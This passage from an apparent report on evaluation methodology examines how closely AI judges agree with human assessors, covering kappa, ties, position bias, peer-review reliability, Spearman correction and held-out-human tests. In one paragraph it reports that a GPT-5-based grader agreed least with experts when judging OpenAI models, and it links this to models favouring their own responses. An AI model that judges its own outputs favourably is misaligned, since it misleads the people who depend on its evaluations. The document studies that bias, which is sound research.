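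Chance alone cannot produce such a large gap between the raw agreement rate and kappa. The experts could prefer either answer or declare a tie. If these three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, but Norman and colleagues report 0.48. Ties are a likelier explanation for much of the difference, because the raw rate leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw rate of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. With chance at one third, that kappa implies about 67% agreement on all pairs, so roughly half of the 34-point gap would come from ties and half from chance. It would be a mistake to subtract 34 points from the figure from the school trials, because judges there had to choose one of the two pieces and could not declare a tie.

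Kappa can also fail because of the order in which a test presents the answers. In RewardBench, another set of chatbot answers, the standard loading method always puts the better answer first. The correct verdict is then the same for every pair, so a judge that is right 95% of the time gets a kappa of zero. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

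Two AI judges can match human preferences about equally often and still differ greatly in their ability to detect errors. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same raw agreement with the experts, at 84% and 85%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Llama picked that answer 66% of the time and Gemini 96%.

A judge with high agreement can also have position bias, a preference for the first or second answer shown. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen agreed with the experts 81% of the time, but it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Its reliability was still 0.99 when it repeated the same comparisons, because it showed the same bias each time.

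To test for verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn against generalising from this because they used only one set of instructions. Another reason for caution is that 21 results this close to zero are surprising, since chance alone would typically produce correlations of 0.01 or 0.02 with 2,391 pairs. If the calculation combined both orders of each pair without reversing the difference in length, any real preference would have cancelled out. Even a correct figure of zero would not prove that length had no weight, because longer answers might have been worse in other ways.

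### Statistics that repeat each other

Papers on AI judges often list several coefficients, but these aren't necessarily separate pieces of evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 such papers and worked out which statistics are independent. For yes-or-no verdicts, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, the usual tie-corrected form of Kendall's $\tau$, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number, so reporting all five adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

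Kappa differs from phi only when the two judges say yes at different rates. In one example, a human says yes to 50 cases out of 100, an AI judge says yes to 60, and they agree on 70, which gives a phi of 0.408 and a kappa of 0.400. With more than two judges, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, but these two statistics typically differ by about 0.001 for three judges and 100 yes-or-no cases.

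Like balanced accuracy, these coefficients do not show whether a judge's errors are mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the full table of verdicts and explaining how the study treated ties and cases a judge declined to assess.

Agreement across several criteria also depends on whether the kappas are averaged or the verdicts are pooled. Suppose an AI judge has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion that applies often and 0.2 on a hard one that applies rarely. The average is 0.55, but Rao and Callison-Burch estimate that pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85. A reader who sees only the pooled figure could easily miss that the judge barely agrees with people on the hard criterion.

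### Matching the marks but not the ranking

When marks are on a longer scale, the statistics can differ sharply. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five AI models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. Five human markers had given an average mark of 66.3 out of 100. The AI average was 52.4 without a mark scheme and 53.6 with one, and it rose to 64.0 when the researchers added five marked example scripts.

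With these examples, the AI's marks and the average human marks put only about 51% of pairs of scripts in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.034). The AI can still seem to mark more accurately than people do if we look only at differences in points. The average of the five models' marks differed from the average human mark by 3.16 points per script, while two human markers typically differed from each other by 6.84.

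The small error is much less impressive than it looks. Averaging five human marks removes most of their random variation, so the averages lie close together. The spread that Yeadon and colleagues report suggests, by a rough calculation, that a program could give every script a mark of 66 without reading it and be wrong by only about 2.3 points, which is less than the AI's error.

This does not prove that the AI judged the essays badly, because the human markers' rankings had an average correlation of just 0.054 with one another, which left almost no shared order for the AI to match. The close match in marks is still no evidence that the AI and the markers used the same criteria.

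Conversely, AI marks can differ greatly from human marks and still rank answers in a similar order. In another part of the study, the AI models marked short physics answers that older AI models had written. When the researchers supplied a deliberately false solution, the average error of the combined AI marks rose from 13% of the available marks to 32%. Their rank correlation with human marks was still 0.77, because the AI marks had become far too harsh but still mostly placed better answers above worse ones.

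### The effect of the grading scale

A coarser scale can raise agreement without any change in the judges' opinions. If the teacher and AI in the opening example could only choose between "high" and "not high", they would agree on 85 essays instead of 70, and kappa would rise from 0.54 to about 0.63.

The choice of scale may affect measured agreement even when every scale allows equally fine distinctions. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six AI models to score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They allowed fractions, so 3.5 out of 5 could mean the same as 70 out of 100. They compared the average human and AI scores using the intraclass correlation, which is high when differences between items are large relative to differences between judges. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840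 on 0–100.

The advantage of the 0–5 scale over 0–100 is very small for 150 items, and on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale gave the best agreement. Li and colleagues therefore favour checking each task separately over using one scale for everything. The type of task affected agreement much more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation was 0.91 for rating how similar two sentences were, but only 0.52 for MT-Bench. The average over the six tasks was 0.72, well below the 0.853 for all items combined. Combining tasks with very different typical scores can raise the correlation, just as easy pairs raise an agreement rate.

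Li and colleagues also found that AI and human scores differed by an average of about 10% of the scale for both sentence similarity and the quality of summaries. But the correlation between the scores was 0.91 for the sentences and only 0.58 for the summaries. This is probably because the summaries were closer together in quality, so an error of the same size was more likely to change their order.

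## How often do human assessors agree on open-ended work?

Human assessors agree closely on some kinds of open-ended work and barely at all on others. Fields can be compared only roughly because researchers report different measures of agreement.

### Essays

*Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, a study of writing in American secondary schools, includes history essays that 18 teachers and graduate students scored from 1 to 6 after three hours of training. The two raters of each essay gave the same score 51% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. Their kappa was only 0.36, but their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79. Raters of PERSUADE, a large collection of argumentative essays also used in the study, had a weighted kappa of 0.75.

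Agreement can be much lower. In Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics essays, the human markers' rankings were almost unrelated. The 85% agreement between No More Marking's teachers isn't directly comparable with the 51% for the history essays, because the teachers only had to choose the better of two pieces. Chance would give 50% agreement on that task, compared with about 23% for exact agreement on the history essays.

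*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that compared language models' scores with human ones. Undergraduates wrote the essays in 24 of the studies and secondary pupils in 19. Among the 38 studies with a usable quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

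Part of the variation comes from the essays, which were in seven languages and ranged from primary-school stories to university coursework. Agreement also depends heavily on the model and instructions. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across models, instructions and sets of essays. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed mark scheme and sample essays. Li, Chen and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because some researchers published only their best result, while others gave an average or a full range.

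The human scores vary in quality too. An AI–human QWK of 0.5 is poor if two trained raters reach 0.79 on the same essays, but it is as good as can be expected if they reach only 0.5. The synthesis collected AI–human figures but not the matching human–human ones, so it cannot show whether low agreement comes from bad AI judging or from essays that people also find hard to score. It is also weak evidence about current models, since most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

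### Creative writing

Psychologists often measure creativity with the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts rate a set of poems or stories independently, using their own sense of what is creative instead of a mark scheme. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites Amabile's work as evidence that expert readers agree well when they rank prose and poetry.

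However, researchers who use the technique usually report the reliability of the panel's average rating, which can be high even when individual experts disagree a lot. If the ratings of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, the reliability of their average is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If ten judges score the same work and the average correlation between two judges' scores is 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.81 for their average score. Yet two of those judges would choose the same piece in only about 60% of random pairs.

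*LitBench* consists of 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where readers vote for the ones they like. The best AI judge without special training picked the story with more votes 73% of the time, and models trained on similar votes reached 78%. These figures measure agreement with the combined votes of many readers, and a single reader might not match those votes any better.

Fein and colleagues also used one of their trained models to rank 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. They showed the top and bottom stories to 46 people in the US and UK, who preferred the top story only 56% of the time. Perhaps these readers disagreed among themselves, or perhaps the model had learned tastes of Reddit users that these readers did not share. The stories may also have been too similar for the ranking to matter much.

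### Research papers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

The two committees agreed on 77% of the papers, but each accepted only about 23%, and random decisions at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Kappa is therefore only about 0.35. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 77% also counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, agreement falls to 73%.

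The results from 2014 were very similar. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26%) and a correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. Since each committee combined the views of several reviewers, individual reviewers probably agree less than the committees did.

The 2021 results also match the human score of 0.66 that Yamada and colleagues compared with their Automated Reviewer's. The human score is calculated by counting one committee's decisions as correct and the other's departures from them as errors, so it measures agreement between two committees, either of which could have been wrong.

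### Professional work and chatbot answers

For *GDPval*, experts from 44 occupations compared a professional's work with an AI model's, and took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of AI work for the first time. Agreement between experts was 71%, on a measure that counts a tie against a win as half an agreement. A grader who called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. When other experts reassessed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's version ahead.

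*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on freelance projects, reports that evaluators agreed 94% of the time on whether the AI had done a project acceptably. When they compared two pieces of AI work and could declare a tie, they agreed only 57% of the time, though they chose opposite winners just 6% of the time. The 94% is less impressive because nearly all the AI work failed. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and evaluators who passed work at random at that rate would agree 95% of the time. AI agents have improved greatly since, so 94% agreement today would be much better than chance.

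Experts in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded. With ties included, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The experts were 58 people, mostly graduate students, and many of their comparisons were easy because the chatbots differed widely in ability. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reanalysed 761 of the comparisons. Individual verdicts matched the majority 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48. The answers of today's leading chatbots are probably closer in quality, which would lower human agreement further.

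### Yes-or-no criteria

People agree more when they only have to decide whether a piece of work meets a specific criterion. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, gives AI agents a real design proposal and scores how many of its flaws they find and fix. Each criterion describes one point that expert reviewers of the original proposal had raised. Two human reviewers each made 852 yes-or-no decisions across 28 AI responses and agreed on 89.6% of them (kappa 0.75). A single AI verdict agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time on average (kappa 0.74). Where the two humans agreed, the majority of nine AI verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time.

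A kappa of 0.75 is far above the 0.35 for the NeurIPS committees. The two tasks differ in many ways, but specific criteria plausibly raise agreement, because a reviewer who only checks whether a response mentions a particular flaw does not have to decide how much the flaw matters.

For the same reason, this kind of agreement is poor evidence of shared criteria. It shows that the AI judges and the humans can recognise the same features, not that they would give them the same weight. In *SLR-Eval*, AI models drafted the criteria from the experts' discussions and proposed a weight for each, and researchers checked both. Two people who agree on every yes-or-no decision could still disagree about the weights, and therefore about which response is better.

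Several studies had both people and AI judge the same work:

| Work judged | Measure | Two humans | AI and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| School history essays | Weighted kappa | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Professional work | Agreement, with half credit for a tie against a win | 71% | 66% |
| Chatbot answers, without ties | Agreement | 81% | 85% |
| Chatbot answers, with ties | Agreement | 63% | 66% |
| Software design criteria | Kappa | 0.75 | 0.74 |

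The AI figure of 66% appears twice, once below the human baseline and once above it. The low figure for essays comes from GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. The automated grader for professional work, based on GPT-5, agreed least with experts when it judged capable OpenAI models. *GDPval* links this to evidence that models often favour their own responses.

### Why assessors disagree

Two assessors may disagree because one was careless, one generally grades more harshly, they understood unclear instructions differently, or they value different things. Only the last is a lasting difference in criteria, but all four lower the agreement rate.

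Severity is the easiest to isolate because it affects all of an assessor's scores. Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference to divide the score that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general severity or leniency, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is left. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so severity explained only about 9% of the variation, and shared and individual opinion each explained about half of the rest.

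The estimate that reviewers share half the variance in their scores may be too high. Cortes and Lawrence note that the model predicts a correlation of 0.50, close to the 0.55 they observed between committees. But 0.50 is the prediction for two individual reviewers. If each committee averaged three independent scores, the same variances would give a correlation of about 0.75. Reviewers on a committee may have influenced each other, which would inflate the model's estimate of how much their scores reflect the quality of the paper. In 2021, the two committees reached unanimous but opposite decisions on 24 papers.

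The individual half is also hard to interpret. Cortes and Lawrence attribute it to subjective opinion, but no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so it also includes carelessness. Timing data can sometimes reveal carelessness. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a study of people paid to rate summaries online, one worker who agreed unusually poorly with the others often submitted scores faster than most people could read the article.

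A more general test is to give assessors the same work again after they have had time to forget it. Suppose each assessor makes the same choice both times on 90% of pairs. Two assessors with the same criteria and the same rate of slips would then also agree on about 90%. If they agree on only 70%, slips cannot explain the difference. Under this simple model, they have settled but opposite preferences on a quarter of the pairs.

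Haldar and Hockenmaier note that such repeat judgements are standard in research on essay grading and medical diagnosis but missing from the human data in existing benchmarks for AI judges. They could measure self-agreement only for AI judges, and the most consistent of the three they tested gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61% of chatbot comparisons. Self-agreement is also easy to confuse with agreement between people. *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* found GPT-4 generally more consistent than humans on 30 essays, but it compared GPT-4's agreement with itself to agreement between different humans.

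Repeat judgements cannot reveal unclear instructions, because an assessor may misread them the same way each time. To test for this, researchers can clarify the instructions for some assessors and see whether their agreement rises. At NeurIPS in 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers reviewers should flag. *Remote Labor Index* instructed its evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would, which should reduce the effect of personal taste.

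Some studies show assessors the opposing verdict. When people disagreed with GPT-4 about chatbot answers, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement, and they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. The NeurIPS organisers showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers they had handled. In only 7% of responses did they say the other committee had been right, while in 45% they stood by the original decision and in 48% they called the paper borderline. Many disagreements over chatbot answers may therefore have been slips or weak preferences, though people may also defer to a confident explanation. The senior reviewers had an incentive not to change their minds, since they had already defended their decisions.

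Stable differences between people should also make their verdicts predictable. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 verdicts on chatbot answers from 32 trained annotators, and gave AI models examples of one person's earlier verdicts, sometimes with that person's explanations. The examples improved the models' predictions of that person's other verdicts by up to 9.9 percentage points, which would not happen if people differed only through random error.

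Some of the improvement may reflect annotators' habits rather than their values, since they also differed in how often they chose "neutral". Those who chose it more often when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73. But only ten people did both tasks, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

NeurIPS also had disagreements that carelessness is unlikely to explain. When co-authors ranked papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though they presumably knew the papers far better than any reviewer did.

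### The baseline depends on who the humans are

Experts do not always agree with each other more than crowd workers do. On SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier report a kappa of 0.49 among crowd workers and 0.41 among experts. The experts' kappa rose to 0.71 after a second round of rating. An AI judge could therefore look better or worse than the experts, depending on which round it is compared with. In *Needle in a Haystack*, crowd workers who had passed a series of screening tasks also agreed with each other more than the experts did.

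Higher agreement does not make the crowd workers better judges, because screening can remove people with unusual but defensible views as well as careless ones.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare AI answers to questions in their fields. An AI judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, well below the 85% that Zheng and colleagues found with graduate students. The lower figures don't show that the AI judge missed what experts value. If two psychologists also agree only 64% of the time, the AI judge agreed with a psychologist as often as another psychologist would.

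Cultural background could matter in the same way. The readers who tested the *LitBench* model all came from the US or UK, and their preferences may not represent readers elsewhere. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI judges matched average ratings but missed differences between groups. A claim that an AI judge "agrees with humans" should therefore specify which humans, and ideally report how much those humans agreed with each other on the same work.

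### Why a low baseline is weak evidence

When human assessors often disagree, an AI judge can easily match their agreement rate, but this is weaker evidence that it shares their criteria. Suppose that human assessors all have the same criteria, that an AI judge has quite different ones, so its underlying preferences correlate with theirs at only 0.6, and that the AI and the humans are equally prone to random slips. If two humans agree on 85% of random pairs, the AI judge will agree with a human on about 68%. If slips are so common that two humans agree on only 60%, the AI judge will reach about 56%. In that case, an AI judge with different criteria is almost as likely to score close to the human baseline as one with the same criteria.

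If human assessors often disagree because they are careless, researchers can average several people's scores and compare the AI judge's scores with the average. Averaging doesn't solve the problem if the assessors value different things. If half of a panel rewards originality in a story and the other half rewards polish, the average score reflects both, and an AI judge could match it closely without sharing the criteria of anyone on the panel.

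## What follows when an AI agrees with people as often as they agree with each other?

Human assessors are inconsistent, which makes their agreement rate easier for an AI judge to match. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula that corrects correlations for such inconsistency. Researchers can use it to estimate how closely an AI judge's preferences would follow the human consensus without random error.

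### Correcting for unreliability

Classical test theory, the framework behind the correction, treats each score as a true score plus a random error. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) applies it to essay marking. An essay's true score is the average mark that the whole population of raters would give it, and a single rater's mark differs from that average by chance. A rater's reliability is the share of the variation in their marks that comes from true scores. Random errors weaken the correlation between two judges:

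$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose the marks of two human assessors have a correlation of 0.60. If they differ only by chance, their true scores are identical, and each assessor has a reliability of 0.60. An AI judge is much steadier, with a reliability of 0.97, and its marks also have a correlation of 0.60 with a single assessor's. Then

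$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.97}} = 0.79$$

This AI judge matches the human baseline, but its correlation with the human consensus is 0.79, so the two share only about 62% of their variance (0.79²). On random pairs of essays, its settled preference would differ from the consensus 21% of the time. A perfect predictor of the consensus would correlate at 0.77 (√0.60) with a single assessor, well above the baseline of 0.60.

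A single human assessor is no closer to the consensus than this AI judge, but human errors are random and average out across assessors. The mean of ten assessors' marks would correlate at 0.97 with the consensus. Averaging ten runs of the AI judge could not raise its correlation above 0.79, because most of its deviation from the consensus is the same in every run.

The share of variance that an AI judge needs in order to match the baseline is simply the correlation between two humans divided by the AI's reliability. With an AI reliability of 0.97, this gives:

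| Correlation between two humans | Variance the AI must share with the consensus | Correlation of a perfect predictor with one human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 21% | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 41% | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 62% | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 82% | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 93% | 0.95 |

The school trials are near the bottom of this table, which helps No More Marking's case. If the 85% baseline is how often two teachers chose the same piece from the same pair, the correlation is 0.89 between two teachers and 0.86 between a teacher and the AI scale. Assuming a reliability of 0.97 for the AI scale, the corrected correlation is 0.93, so the AI shares about 86% of its variance with the teachers' consensus. If the baseline instead compares each teacher with a near-perfect scale, the corrected correlation is 0.98. Both figures depend on an assumed reliability and are affected by the trials' weaknesses. Even so, they suggest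 that the AI orders typical pieces much as teachers collectively would. At a correlation of 0.93, it would still differ from the teachers' consensus on about 12% of random pairs.

Beating a single rater means much less when single raters are less reliable. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses ratings that 80 trained people gave to language learners' speech. Their average fluency rating was so reliable that a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it, but a typical rater reached only 0.62. A model with a correlation of 0.65 would beat the typical rater but leave more than half of the variation in the average rating unexplained.

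Some researchers estimate the shared variance directly. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses a statistic called the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (\text{AI score} - \text{true score})^2}{\text{variance of true scores}}$$

This is better than treating one person's mark as the right answer. However, the study recommends comparing the AI's figure with a second human rater's, which brings back the original problem. In the example above, the AI judge and a human assessor would both have a PRMSE of 0.60 once their marks were on the best-fitting scale.

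The correction is also unstable when human reliability is very low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges against workers' ratings in different occupations, estimates a reliability of 0.093 for the average human rating of an occupation. That implies a maximum correlation of about 0.30, but the study's margin of error allows anything from 0.14 to 0.40. An AI judge with an observed correlation of 0.14 might therefore match the human consensus perfectly or only weakly, with a corrected correlation of 0.35.

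### If people disagree because they value different things

The calculation so far treats all human disagreement as noise. If some of it reflects different values, assessors' true scores differ, so their correlation with each other understates each one's reliability. A better estimate would then be self-consistency, the correlation between repeat judgements by the same person. The next table varies only self-consistency and keeps every observed correlation between judges at 0.60.

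| Correlation between one person's repeated marks | Two people, after correction | AI judge and one person, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the top row, people share all their criteria and the AI judge differs from them. In the bottom row, every person has settled preferences of their own, and the AI resembles each of them about as much as they resemble each other. The observed agreement is the same in both cases. Without repeat judgements, researchers can't tell which row is closer to the truth.

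Even in the bottom row, the AI may differ from people in ways they don't differ from each other. Teachers might disagree about how much originality matters, while the AI differs from all of them by rewarding length. The AI's correlation with teachers could still be the same as the teachers' correlation with each other. If all the teachers share a bias, for example against messy handwriting, that bias becomes part of the "true" score, and an AI judge that ignored handwriting would look less accurate.

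### A fairer human baseline

Researchers often combine several human ratings into an average or median, measure how well an AI judge agrees with it, and compare the result with the agreement between individual people. This favours the AI because the combined rating contains less random error than an individual's, which makes it easier to agree with.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this advantage with three sets of ratings from software engineering:

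- 1,163 summaries of Java or Python code. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for content, conciseness and fluency.
- 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six volunteers rated from 0 to 4 how well each message described what had changed and why.
- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students rated from 1 to 5 for readability.

For each set, He and colleagues took the AI judge that had performed best in the original research: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They then gave humans the same kind of target as the AI. They held out one rater, took the median of the others' ratings, and repeated this for every rater. The baseline is Krippendorff's alpha over all the resulting pairs:

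$$\alpha_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\left(\{(\text{median}_{k \neq j}\, h_{ik},\; h_{ij})\}\right)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is person $j$'s rating of item $i$, and the median covers everyone except person $j$.

| What the judges rated | Agreement among humans | Held-out human and the others' median | AI judge and the human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of Java summaries | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content of Python summaries | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
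| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the usual comparison, the AI judges beat humans on readability and on explanations of why the code changed. When they are compared with a held-out human instead, they lose on both, though the readability gap could be due to chance. They also lose on the conciseness and fluency of summaries in both programming languages, and humans lead in all nine of these comparisons.

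The result also holds for newer models. With the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored significantly lower than the held-out human in all nine comparisons. CodeVisionary, a system in which several AI agents negotiate a score, did about as well as a person on readability and conciseness but not on the other criteria. These shortfalls don't prove that the models valued different features, because alpha also falls when a judge is generally harsher or more lenient than people.

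He and colleagues also sorted the items by how much people had agreed about them. For the commit messages, "high" consensus meant all six ratings were the same, "partial" meant they spanned one point, and "low" meant they spanned two points or more. Half of the messages had low consensus on how well they explained the reason for a change. On these, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63 and the held-out human's was 0.57, a difference small enough to be chance. Agreement among the raters was only 0.40, and comparing GPT-4 with that figure made it seem clearly better than a human. When He and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of with the median, it kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07.

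Some of the AI's apparent success on disputed items comes from how researchers select them. On the content of summaries that all three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the held-out human's alpha was about zero. Selecting items because the raters disagreed lowers the held-out human's agreement with the other raters. The AI's scores played no part in the selection, so its alpha isn't lowered in the same way.

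To measure this effect, He and colleagues ran a control with no AI. They put one human in the AI's place as judge and selected the summaries on which the other two people disagreed. The human judge beat the baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was 0.26 and 0.30. An ordinary person can appear "superhuman" on disputed work, so a similar lead for an AI is not evidence of better judgement. There were few such summaries (23 in Java and 68 in Python when all three raters defined the group), which is another reason to give the AI's lead little weight.

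He and colleagues propose a summary score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, which avoids medians. It measures the distance between a judge's ratings and each person's, scaled so that random scoring gets 0 and the typical distance between two people gets 1. Items count for more when people agree on them more closely. GPT-4 scored 0.75 for judging what had changed and 0.87 for judging why. A score above 1 need not mean better judgement. If three people rate a piece 4, 4 and 3, their ratings differ from each other by 0.67 points on average, but a judge who chooses 4 differs from theirs by only 0.33 on average.

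An AI judge can match a held-out human, which is a fair baseline, and still have different criteria. For example, a held-out human and the steady AI judge with a corrected correlation of 0.79 would both have a correlation of 0.75 with the average of ten people. An equally steady AI judge that fully shared the human consensus would reach 0.95. Researchers who want to learn about criteria should therefore compare an AI judge with this ceiling as well as with a single person.

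### Tests for replacing a human rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a formal test around the held-out human. Its purpose is to decide whether an AI judge can replace a human rater, and it works as follows:

1. At least three people and the AI judge rate the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. Researchers set one person aside. For each item, they check how closely that person and the AI each match the remaining people.
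3. They calculate $\rho_{\text{AI}}$, the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_{\text{human}}$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether $\rho_{\text{AI}} > \rho_{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of using AI. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 if the humans are experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
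5. They repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, the AI and an expert might tie on 70 of 100 items, with the AI closer to the other experts on 12 and the expert closer on 18. Then $\rho_{\text{AI}}$ is 0.82 and $\rho_{\text{human}}$ is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI wins even though the expert was closer more often. With an allowance of 0.1, the difference would be too uncertain for the AI to win.

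Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the chatbot comparisons on which Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 beat the human baseline. The exception may partly reflect a shortage of data, since each expert had judged only about 80 of the comparisons. The results also depended heavily on the allowance, with almost every model passing almost everywhere when it was above 0.3 and almost all failing when it was below 0.05.

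Passing Calderon and colleagues' test may reveal little about a judge's criteria. Human raters of news summaries gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed with the best result on this criterion, yet its scores across all the summaries had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues recommend an adjustment for such lopsided ratings. They also prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority verdict, or the average if the ratings are numbers. How the judge makes its predictions doesn't matter, so a judge that relied on length would do just as well if length predicted the majority.

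The original test requires the same people to rate all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that works even if different people rate different items, provided that each item has at least three human ratings. It repeatedly draws panels of three ratings, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much alpha changes. By default, the AI passes if the replacement very probably increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%. For instance, if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56 when the AI's rating is included. Neither test could use No More Marking's existing data, because several teachers would rarely have judged the same pair.

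Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. On a set of images with known correct labels, they compared 45 combinations of model and instructions. Nine were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed. None of the other 36 did. The test seems to work as intended, but it becomes unreliable when people barely agree, since random answers could pass in simulations with a human alpha below 0.1.

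If an AI agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, that supports using its rating in place of one human rating, for this task and similar items, without much harm to the panel's agreement. It does not establish that the AI shares the panel's criteria. The AI judge with a corrected correlation of 0.79 agrees with each person exactly as well as they agree with each other, so adding it to the panel would leave agreement unchanged. Replacing the whole panel with copies of it would be much riskier, because the copies would all deviate from the human consensus in the same direction.

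Omar and colleagues note that their test can't detect errors that the AI shares with people. The test can also hide the AI's disagreements with a smaller group. Four models passed on a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

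### "Human-like" and "super-consistent" judges

A different test treats an AI judge as suspicious if it agrees with people unusually well. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, compared 54 models with three experts on 1,994 AI-written answers to questions. The experts and models scored each answer against a reference solution. In the first step, a model needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 models achieved this. The second step calculates the model's average kappa with the three experts and compares it with the kappas between the experts themselves:

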